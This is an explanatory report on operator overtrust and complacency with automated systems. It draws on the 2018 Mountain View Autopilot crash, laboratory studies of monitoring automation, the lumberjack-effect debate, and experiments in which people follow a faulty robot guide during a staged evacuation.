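# Overtrust in Autonomous Systems: Why Operators Rely on Unreliable Robots and How a Robot Might Detect It

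## What overtrust is

Overtrust is trust in a robot or other automated system beyond what its performance justifies. A person who overtrusts a machine expects it to succeed more often than it does, and so may leave it in control when they should take over. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, first studied the problem in aircraft autopilots and factory automation, and had named it by the end of the 1990s. Robotics took it up later, as Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues recount in *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda that grew out of a 2020 workshop. This report focuses on the operator, meaning anyone who supervises an automated system and can take over from it, including the driver of a partly automated car.

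One such driver was a software engineer on his way to work through Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. He had switched on Tesla's Autopilot, a partial driving automation system that steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Where an exit ramp leaves the highway, the car steered into the paved wedge between the two roads, sped up, and hit the barrier at the end of it at about 71 mph. The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died of his injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a game was open in the foreground on his phone.

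He knew about the fault. Four days earlier he had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same split in the road. Investigators found two earlier swerves in the car's data, on February 27 and March 19, apparently at that spot. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. Phone logs show the game was in use on every commute that week, including the morning of the text.

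The NTSB named two causes, the steering error and the driver's lack of response. It attributed the lack of response to distraction (probably by the game) and "overreliance" on Autopilot, and added that the car's ineffective monitoring of its driver had encouraged his "complacency". Overreliance, complacency and overtrust are different things, although people often use the words interchangeably, and a method for detecting one can miss the others.

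### Trust, reliance and reliability

A machine's reliability is the probability that it does a given task correctly under given conditions. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, describe a hypothetical vehicle trained mostly on highway data, which handles highways without help but does worse on city streets. An average over both would understate its reliability on highways and overstate it on city streets.

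Trust is the operator's belief about how reliable the system is, and the resulting willingness to depend on it. Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the system rather than doing or checking it. This distinction owes much to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition of trust is among the most common in the field. They borrow a four-step sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Engineers who want a number to compute with usually shorten the sequence and treat trust as the operator's estimate of a probability.

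Calibration is how well trust matches reliability when both are measured on the same scale. Lee and See draw it as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent what Lee and See call distrust and others call under-trust.

Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in particular cases, so they add two further properties. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with a system's capability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they are about as confident in a system that works half the time as in one that almost never fails. Specificity is whether trust applies to the right part of the system at the right time. For example, a driver might trust a car's lane-keeping but not the whole car, or trust the lane-keeping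 only on a certain stretch of road in a certain light.

The Mountain View driver is hard to place on this scheme. On March 19 his trust was quite specific, since he knew where Autopilot went wrong. Nobody knows what he thought on the 23rd. He may have expected the car to get through the split, as it may have done on other mornings (the 15 days of data showed only two swerves). Or he may still have believed that the car could not handle the split, but lost track of where he was while he played. He overtrusted the car at that spot only in the first case.

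The second case is closer to complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Aroyo and colleagues give overtrust a more active meaning, in which the person assumes a capability that the system lacks, whereas complacency is a lapse of vigilance. That assumption may lead to the lapse, but the lapse also has other causes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A phone game competes for attention in much the same way.

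Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence. Examples are a doctor who drops a correct diagnosis because the software proposes another, and a pilot who overlooks a failing engine because no warning light came on. Aroyo and colleagues use the term more loosely, for the belief that a technology is more capable than it is, which makes it almost indistinguishable from overtrust. The narrower sense is more useful because it gives the belief and the way of deciding separate names.

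### Misuse, disuse and abuse

An older vocabulary classifies cases by what people do with automation, whatever they believe about it. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. They define misuse as overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and disuse as neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers, undermining their benefit.

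False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will give about ten false alarms for each real fault. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right most of the times it sounds, but will miss the real faults.

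Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. For example, a driver whose car steers itself correctly for weeks is left with nothing to do but watch, a job few people would design on purpose. Parasuraman and Riley point out that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An account of overtrust should therefore consider the decisions of designers and managers as well as the operator's behavior.

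Misuse and overtrust often occur together, and Lee and See depict overtrust as leading to misuse. But misuse is an action, and a person can misuse a system for reasons other than a mistaken belief.

### Three definitions of overtrust

In the simplest definition, overtrust is trust that is higher than the machine's reliability. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) formalizes this using *R*, the probability that the machine succeeds at a task, and *T*, the operator's estimate of *R*. Overtrust is *T* > *R*, and under-trust is *T* < *R*.

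They do not stop there, because *T* is difficult to measure. They bring in the operator's own ability as a second yardstick. Let *C* be the probability that the operator succeeds at the task by hand, and *S* the operator's estimate of *C*, in other words self-confidence. On their working definition, which they went on to build into a detection method and test with a simulated drone, an operator overtrusts the machine when two things hold at once:

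- *T* > *S*: the operator thinks the machine is the better of the two at the task;
- *C* > *R*: the machine is in fact the worse of the two.

A case can count as overtrust under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 80% of the time, the operator believes it succeeds 95% of the time, and the operator working alone would succeed 70% of the time. The operator's trust is 15 points too high, which is overtrust in the first sense, but handing over the task is still the right decision because the robot succeeds more often. If the robot instead succeeded 60% of the time and the operator believed it succeeded 85% of the time, trust would again be too high, and relying on the robot would lead to ten more failures per 100 tasks than doing them by hand.

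The inequalities also imply that an operator can judge the robot correctly and still overtrust it, as Okamura and Yamada define the term. Suppose the robot would succeed 60% of the time and the operator knows this. If the operator would succeed 70% of the time but expects to succeed only 50% of the time, they may wrongly hand the task to the robot because they underestimate themselves.

| Robot succeeds (*R*) | Operator's estimate of that (*T*) | Operator alone succeeds (*C*) | Operator's estimate of that (*S*) | Trust above reliability? | Wrongly thinks the robot better? |
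|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 70% | 70% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 85% | 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 50% | No | Yes |

When operators judge their own ability correctly, the case in the third row cannot occur, and anyone who overtrusts in the second sense also overtrusts in the first.

Which definition is better depends on the purpose. The comparison with the operator's own ability identifies when delegation is already making results worse. The plain comparison of trust with reliability gives earlier warning. The operator in the first row is right to delegate now, but because they believe the robot is 95% reliable, they will probably keep delegating after fog or worn lane markings have reduced its reliability to 60%.

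Okamura and Yamada's version also assumes that either the robot or the person does the task, which does not fit partial driving automation well. The Mountain View driver was allowed to let the car steer, but he had to keep watching. The relevant comparison in such a car is between the system with a supervisor and the system without one. A driver could be right that Autopilot holds a lane better than they do and still badly misjudge how much difference supervision makes.

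Neither inequality accounts for the harm a failure causes, but a third definition does. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, whose wording Aroyo and colleagues quote, describe overtrust as misunderstanding the risk of an action because the person underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. Risk here is roughly chance multiplied by loss. Suppose, as before, that the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the operator 70%, but that each robot failure does twice as much harm as an operator failure. In 100 tasks, the robot's 20 failures would do as much harm as 40 operator failures, and the operator would have had only 30. Delegating is now the wrong choice, but an operator who knows the robot's success rate exactly could still delegate if they underestimate the harm its failures do.

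This fits how people talk about dangerous machines, and it matters for robots that guide people out of burning buildings, where one wrong turn may be fatal. It also makes overtrust harder to detect, because the harm a failure does depends on things outside both the machine and its operator. In Mountain View, a crash eleven days earlier had wrecked the cushion in front of the concrete barrier, and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB found that this made the driver's injuries worse, so the same steering error would probably have done less harm two weeks earlier.

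Researchers have not settled on one definition of overtrust. Aroyo and colleagues report that participants at the 2020 workshop struggled to agree on necessary and sufficient conditions, and that one participant found it strange to put trust on a scale that runs past the desirable amount. They could agree on something close to the first definition, that people expect more of the system than it can do.

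### Why reliance does not prove overtrust

Okamura and Yamada infer trust from the operator's behaviour, because behaviour is what a machine can observe. They infer that *T* > *S* if the operator hands the task over, and the opposite if the operator keeps it. This is reasonable in an experiment where people have a single task and nothing else to gain.

Outside such a setting, the inference is weaker. Suppose an operator minds three machines and knows that one of them gets only 60% of its items right. Doing that machine's work by hand would raise its accuracy to 70% but leave the other two unwatched. If the operator leaves it running, this looks exactly like overtrust to an observer, but the operator's belief is correct and the decision may be too. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. They also note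 that operators may trust a system fully and still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, defines overtrust as wrongly diagnosing a system as trustworthy, and overreliance as choosing a wrong action based on that diagnosis. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) kept this distinction in a more detailed framework.

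Inagaki's example is automatic emergency braking. Drivers almost never see it work, so they have little evidence to judge it by, and some may trust it far too much. But it acts only in the last few seconds before a collision. A driver gains nothing by leaving the braking to it and would have no time to step in if it failed. Inagaki therefore expects little overreliance on such a system, even from drivers who overtrust it. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, works for hours at a time and frees the driver to do other things, so on this argument overtrust is more likely to lead to overreliance. The argument is purely theoretical, but it plausibly explains why the same excess of trust should do more harm in one system than in another.

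Sanneman and Shah recommend measuring trust with both a questionnaire and a behavioural measure. That suits a laboratory, but Okamura and Yamada point out that in ordinary use questionnaires are too intrusive, and physiological measures such as heart rate usually need special hardware.

To detect overtrust in the plain sense, a robot must therefore estimate both its operator's trust and its own reliability at the current task under current conditions. It cannot observe trust, so it has to infer it from the operator's reliance and any signs of workload and attention. It may also be unable to tell when it has become unreliable, which leaves it nothing to compare the operator's trust with. For example, Autopilot gave no alert as it steered out of its lane in Mountain View, because the fault lay in the same vision software that predicted where the lane was.

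## Laboratory experiments on watching automation

Complacency is easier to study in a laboratory than overtrust because it is a behavior. An experimenter can make an automated system fail at known moments and count how many failures a person catches. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did this in two experiments with 40 people and a flight simulation on a desktop computer, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already briefly reported a 24-person experiment, apparently the first of the two.

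### The simulated cockpit

Each participant had three tasks to do at once, in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in the middle of its window. They switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and now and then a pump stopped working for a minute. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, but a computer did most of that.

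Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. When the automation detected this, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the fault cleared by itself, whether or not the participant had noticed it.

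For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5%) for half of these people and 9 of the 16 (56%) for the other half. For the second group, the reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the target and the fuel because a computer was handling the gauges, but to supervise the computer because it was not completely reliable. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

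In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's failures they caught. After that, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more, and the gap widened as the sessions went on. After 40 minutes, that group was catching more than 80% of the failures, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. When the automation shut off completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up.

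Whether the constant automation caught 87.5% of the faults or 56% made no significant difference. This is surprising, because if complacency simply grew with reliability, people with the better automation should have missed a larger share of its failures. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots and found that high constant reliability increased complacency.

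In the second of the 1993 experiments, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. The poor performance in the first experiment appeared only when people had other tasks to do, so it wasn't caused by poor eyesight or gauges that were too hard to read.

The automation in all of these experiments failed far more often than a commercial product does. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in the 1992 report that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this. If faults were as common as in their simulation, automation that caught 99% of them would fail about once an hour, so an experimenter would need days of each participant's time to measure a detection rate.

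### Why people stop looking

One explanation is that attention is limited and the manual tasks used it up. Another experiment in the 1992 report supports this. There, participants watched the gauges without help, and when a computer took over the tracking for ten minutes they detected more of the deviations and responded faster. (The gain faded with practice, and the improvement in accuracy was on the edge of statistical significance.)

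But limited attention can't be the whole explanation. People whose automation varied in reliability watched the gauges better than the constant-reliability group, and their measured performance at tracking and managing fuel was no worse. So the constant-reliability group presumably had attention left over that they didn't use on the gauges.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens each time they encounter it again and it behaves the same way. The view has less chance to harden if the automation changes every ten minutes. The experiment confirmed the prediction about detection, but it is only indirect evidence about what people were thinking.

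The simulation also gave participants little chance to find out what they were missing. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about one in three failures, because each is visible for ten seconds. If the automation fixed 14 faults in a block and missed two, they would see two-thirds of a failure per block on average. If the red light drew their eye whenever the automation worked, they would also see all 14 successes. From what they saw, they would estimate that the automation was about 95% reliable, when the true figure is 87.5%. With the worse automation, they would estimate 79% when the true figure is 56%.

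An operator who overestimates the automation's reliability has less reason to check it, so they check less often, see even fewer failures, and raise their estimate further. Someone who stopped checking altogether would have no evidence that the automation ever failed. Complacency therefore contributes to overtrust as well as resulting from it. The experiment probably made this feedback loop stronger than it is in many workplaces, since a real fault does not usually disappear after ten seconds without consequences.

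Simple learning may be enough to produce this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model of an operator, built in the style of a neural network. The model reproduces the basic decline in monitoring, the effect of varying reliability, and the effect of periodically handing the task back to the operator, a known way to prevent complacency. People may not learn in the same way, but the model shows that complacency does not require laziness or a bad attitude.

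Lisanne Bainbridge had anticipated much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay on industrial control. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then expect the same operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. She doubted that anyone could do this monitoring, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

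Taking over from automation is also hard. An operator who runs a plant by hand keeps in mind what the process is likely to do next and what they have decided to do about it. That knowledge takes time to build up, and an operator who has only been watching may have to act without it. Skills also fade without use. The first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, and Bainbridge pointed out that later generations would not have those skills.

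The half-hour limit does not explain the 1993 results very well, because the constant group had fallen well behind after about 20 minutes, while people who had only the gauges to watch did well. But the 1993 display was busy, with sixteen faults in ten minutes, and Bainbridge was writing about displays on which little happens. A driver on an empty highway is closer to Bainbridge's case, and a driver playing a phone game is closer to Parasuraman's.

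*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, reports complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. According to the review, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice from the aid. A commission error can involve a failure to check as well as bad judgement, since the operator may never have opened the readings that contradicted the advice. This is roughly why the review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

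### How often should an operator look?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator checked the display less often than an optimal observer would have. An operator with several displays must look away from each of them most of the time, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Their argument challenges the assumption made so far that people who missed failures should have been looking more often.

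In the simulated cockpit, a failure lasts ten seconds, so as long as glances are at least ten seconds apart, each glance has a separate chance of finding a failure. That chance is one in 30 with two failures in 600 seconds and about one in nine with seven.

Suppose that each glance slightly reduces the operator's tracking accuracy, and that catching one failure makes up for the loss from 20 glances. With the better automation, it takes 30 glances to catch a failure, so the best policy is never to look. With the worse automation, it takes only about nine, so the best policy is to glance every ten seconds and catch every failure. Detection rates alone therefore can't show whether an operator is complacent, because one who misses every failure of the better automation is behaving optimally, while one who misses half the failures of the worse automation is complacent.

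How often an operator should check the automation also depends on the goal. An operator told to catch every failure has to glance at it every ten seconds, however rare failures are. Bagheri and Jamieson developed a similar standard for monitoring in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In their model, the best sampling strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability.

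When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others but had become more efficient over time. They considered this inconsistent with complacency, presumably because a complacent operator should get worse as the automation goes on working. That is a reasonable argument against a growing lapse of vigilance, but a weaker one against the claim that people checked too little at the start, since an inefficient strategy can improve and still be inefficient.

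The 1993 design answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. Averaged over the high and low levels, the two groups had the same number of failures to find, but the constant group found fewer of them and did no measurably better at anything else. It was therefore probably not making the best use of its attention.

Even so, some of the difference between the groups may have been sensible. Someone who has noticed that the automation's reliability changes can't be sure how well it is working now, so they have more reason to keep checking it than someone whose automation has behaved the same way for an hour.

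A group of researchers in Berlin used a different kind of task, in which they could specify beforehand how much checking was enough. An automated aid diagnoses a fault in a simulated plant, and the operator can verify the diagnosis by opening certain readings. Anyone who accepts it without opening all of them has checked too little to know that it is right. This standard is clearer than a detection rate, although it leaves open how much the extra checks would have interfered with the operator's other tasks. In the group's first experiment of this kind, participants often checked too little, and those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

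The benefit of such training was narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave 24 people a simulated plant to run with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced failures that the system missed, while the others were only told that this could happen. The first group was later less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors, but it was just as complacent about diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors.

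This finding refines the 2010 review's conclusion about practice. Hours of practice with an aid that usually works give people more reasons to trust it, whereas a failure during training teaches them that it can fail. But participants learned only that the alarm could fail, and did not learn to doubt the rest of the system. In Lee and See's terms, their trust became better calibrated for the alarm only, and correcting their trust in the other function would probably take a separate failure.

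Errors labelled "complacency" can have causes other than neglect. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that many of them come from decision-making under uncertainty, and depend on the particular case as well as on the operator's skills and the computer's design. For example, an operator may study an ambiguous reading carefully and conclude that all is well partly because no alarm has sounded. If the alarm is usually right, this is a sensible use of evidence, but it will still lead to an omission error when the alarm misses a problem, and telling the operator to look more carefully would not help.

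### More automation and worse failures

The 1993 experiment varied how often the automation worked, while other experiments varied how much of the job it did, which researchers call the degree of automation. Medical software, for example, might only flag abnormal symptoms, or it might also diagnose them, recommend a treatment, and run the pump that delivers the drug. Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to give better results while the automation works and worse results when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

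The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and the operator had to do the task by hand. More automation therefore went with better routine results and somewhat worse recovery.

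The second figure rests on nine experiments. Five showed the expected decline, three showed essentially no change, and one showed the opposite. The method was also crude, because it counted conditions as different only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference, and it ignored the size of the effect. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so using them would have meant leaving out most of the papers.

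The decline in performance after a breakdown was much steeper (−0.90) in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. This result has become a common argument for keeping people involved in decisions, but it came from a search for patterns after the main results were in. Six experiments made the comparison, and only two of them seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. That is not much support for a design rule, though the idea is plausible because choosing an action forces an operator to keep track of the situation.

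Parasuraman's participants, in the simulated cockpit, had to notice that the automation had missed something. The experiments in the meta-analysis measured how well people performed once they had to take over, which is closer to Bainbridge's worry about knowledge and skill. An operator could be good at noticing failures but bad at taking over, or the reverse.

### Professionals in control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts at the task. Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the few experiments that came from complex work settings and concluded that these gave little support to the lumberjack effect. They also doubted that the ranking method could support conclusions of this kind.

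*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examined the lumberjack predictions with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators used a computerized procedure system to help them test the plant's pressure relief system, with one manual version and three degrees of automation. More automation did not significantly worsen their handling of a valve that failed to close. Their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing, was better with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

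Wickens and colleagues replied, convincingly, that the wrong component had failed. The stuck valve was part of the plant, and the procedure system worked throughout. An assistant that helps people manage faults, and does not fail, should if anything make them better at managing a stuck valve. A fair test would have had the procedure system itself break down or recommend a wrong step, just as a test of whether lane-keeping makes drivers complacent would have the lane-keeping fail rather than a tyre.

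Their other criticisms vary in strength. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off. Each condition had eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference. The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more "out of the loop" with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. That is defensible, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the ratings if the study could not have shown a drop in performance.

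*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, gives the sceptics some support from another complex control setting. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. But a disruption is not necessarily a failure of the automation, so the objection about the valve may apply here too.

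Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning have since asked what researchers should count as an automation failure, beginning with airliner accidents in which the answer was complicated. This is useful because most laboratory failures are simple. The automation misses a fault or stops working, and there is one correct response. In an accident, the system may be doing exactly what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee.

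The dispute has little bearing on the narrower finding about complacency. It is uncertain whether professionals recover less well from a failure when more of their work is automated, but there is much stronger evidence that they sometimes fail to notice a failure, since the 2010 review reports complacency among experts.

### Stated trust and actual dependence

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both people's trust in automation and how much they relied on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so a questionnaire about trust may not identify the people who are likely to stop checking.

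Trust may affect reliance even when the two correlate only weakly across people. Each person might rely more on a system when their own trust in it rises, but differences in workload, habit and skill could hide this pattern when researchers compare people. People also use rating scales differently, so one operator's five out of seven may express the same level of trust as another's six.

The result suggests that a mistaken belief is often not the main cause of complacency. In the simulated cockpit, a participant could know from the instructions that the automation missed some faults and still not look at the gauges because the target was drifting out of its window.

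## Experiments with robots that make mistakes

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had people choose whether to follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. This was their only decision, whereas the people in the simulated cockpit had several tasks to do at once. Half of the participants in the evacuation study had watched the same robot lose its way a few minutes earlier.

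### A robot guide in a smoke-filled hallway

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which volunteers, mostly Georgia Tech college students, expected to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room. It led some of them into the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice before going on to the right one.

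Once the conference room door was shut, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants opened the door and saw the robot, lit with red lights, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the other way out, the doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that 13 of them had seen it go straight to the conference room and 13 had seen it take the detour.

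The group then tested more obvious failures on another 16 people. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For six, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a darkened room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two squeezed past the furniture, two stayed beside the robot, and two left the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it, and three used the marked exit.

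Afterwards, most participants said they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because nobody would program it to lead people astray. Few had noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggested that under time pressure the robot had become an "authority figure".

Thirteen people is a small sample, but it is large enough to support the main result. If only 80% of people would follow a robot that had lost its way, all 13 would follow it about one time in 18. The detour may still have lowered their trust, but not enough to change what they did.

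It is less clear that following the robot was a mistake. The exit at the back was real, and the hallway participants had come in through was full of smoke, so someone with no opinion of the robot might have gone the same way. The darkened room is a better test of overtrust because the robot's pointing was the only reason to go there. Only two of six people followed its directions.

The danger was also staged, and participants rated its realism low. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were safe, or followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. They may also have trusted the university not to lead them into danger, which would be a reasonable belief about the university rather than a mistaken one about the robot.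 The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### The same mistake on a screen

The result surprised the researchers because people in their simulations had behaved differently. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes the closest comparison, a computer game in which people recruited online went through a similar evacuation. A simulated robot led each player to a meeting room, either directly or after a detour through another room. Text on the screen then announced a fire alarm, and the player had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

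Among players the robot had guided directly, 71% followed it afterward, but only 24% of those it had led on a detour did. Players saw the detour as a failure, since 98% of those who went directly said the robot had done a good job, compared with 36% of those who took the detour.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an experiment in which people chose whether to use a robot guide in a simulated maze. Those who chose one got a robot that went straight to the exit, wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. They then chose again before a new maze. In one version, the 106 participants lost part of a $1 bonus if they were slow to get out. In the other, the 129 participants had instructions to act as they would in a real emergency, and they "survived" only if they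 got out in time.

| Setting | Relied on the robot after good guidance | Relied on it after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Real building, artificial smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Simulated office, imagined fire | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Simulated maze, imagined emergency | 29 of 30 | About half of 60 |
| Simulated maze, cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |

The maze figures exclude everyone who declined to use the robot at the start, so they cover only people who were already willing to use it.

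In the bonus version, the number of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53%, while the number who used it fell by only 30%. The instructions had told them that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and 50 cents alone, so for someone who only wanted the money, the robot was worth choosing only if it was more likely than not to be good. But 15 of the 42 people who went back to a failed robot said they did so out of curiosity, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. Six had not realised that it had performed badly. A robot that inferred trust only from people's choices would have counted all 42 as trusting it.

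A one-sentence message could also persuade people to follow the robot again, without giving them any evidence that it had improved. In the simulated office, some players who had been through the detour saw a speech bubble above the robot that read "I promise to be a better guide this time." When the promise appeared during the emergency, they followed the robot about as often as players who had never seen it fail. The promise had no significant effect when it appeared straight after the detour. The message "This exit is closer" also worked during the emergency, although the robot's exit was no closer than the marked one.

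The size of this effect is uncertain because Robinette and colleagues dropped players who could not recall the message, while the groups that saw no message took no such test. The players who remained may have been more attentive than those in the other groups.

A sense of real danger might explain why mistakes mattered on a screen but not in the building. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach suggest that it may make people more inclined to hand responsibility to a robot, but the low realism scores count against this explanation. The building also differed from the simulation in other ways. Participants there had a physical machine in front of them, smoke in the hallway, and a university running the experiment around them. Online players had none of these, and they could plainly see the exit sign on their screens.

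Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that simulation results on evacuation need support from experiments with real robots, because people under threat behave differently from people in a laboratory. That is sensible, but a staged fire may make people more obedient than a real one would, because they know or suspect that someone planned it.

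The closest thing to a replication is *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), in which a smoke alarm surprised 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This makes it unlikely that the 2016 result was a fluke of one small sample, but it is evidence that people will generally follow a robot, not that they will follow one that has just failed.

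Evacuees may also have to choose between following a robot and following a crowd. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) added a crowd of animated human figures to a simulated evacuation and had the robot direct people a different way from the crowd. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation.

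### Operators who could take over

Evacuees can ignore a robot but cannot take control of it, so evacuation experiments cannot test whether people leave a poorly performing robot in charge. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, using a real robot on a slalom course. Operators could let it drive itself or switch to a shared mode, in which they did part of the driving.

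The autonomous mode became less reliable at preset places early, in the middle or late in the run. After each wrong turn, an audio message told the operator how many there had been so far and what they would cost. The experimenters also gave operators a secondary task and made the workload high enough that they would need the autonomous mode to finish in time.

The drops in reliability changed both how much operators trusted the robot and when they switched modes. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the runs in which reliability had dropped and counted 400 switches. Operators switched most when the drop came in the middle of the run (181 times, against 125 for an early drop and 94 for a late one). Only 39 of the 400 switches, about 10%, followed from a warning. The counts seem to include switches back into autonomous mode, which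 a warning about a wrong turn would hardly prompt, but even so, the warnings do not explain most of the switches.

The evidence on how quickly operators took over is inconsistent. In the original analysis, they took twice as long to leave autonomous mode after a drop in the middle of the run as after an early one. Among the few switches that followed a warning, however, Kaniarasu and colleagues found the longest delays when the drop came early. They inferred that people need longer to recognise a problem when they have just started using the robot. Neither pattern is strong evidence, because there were so few switches to compare.

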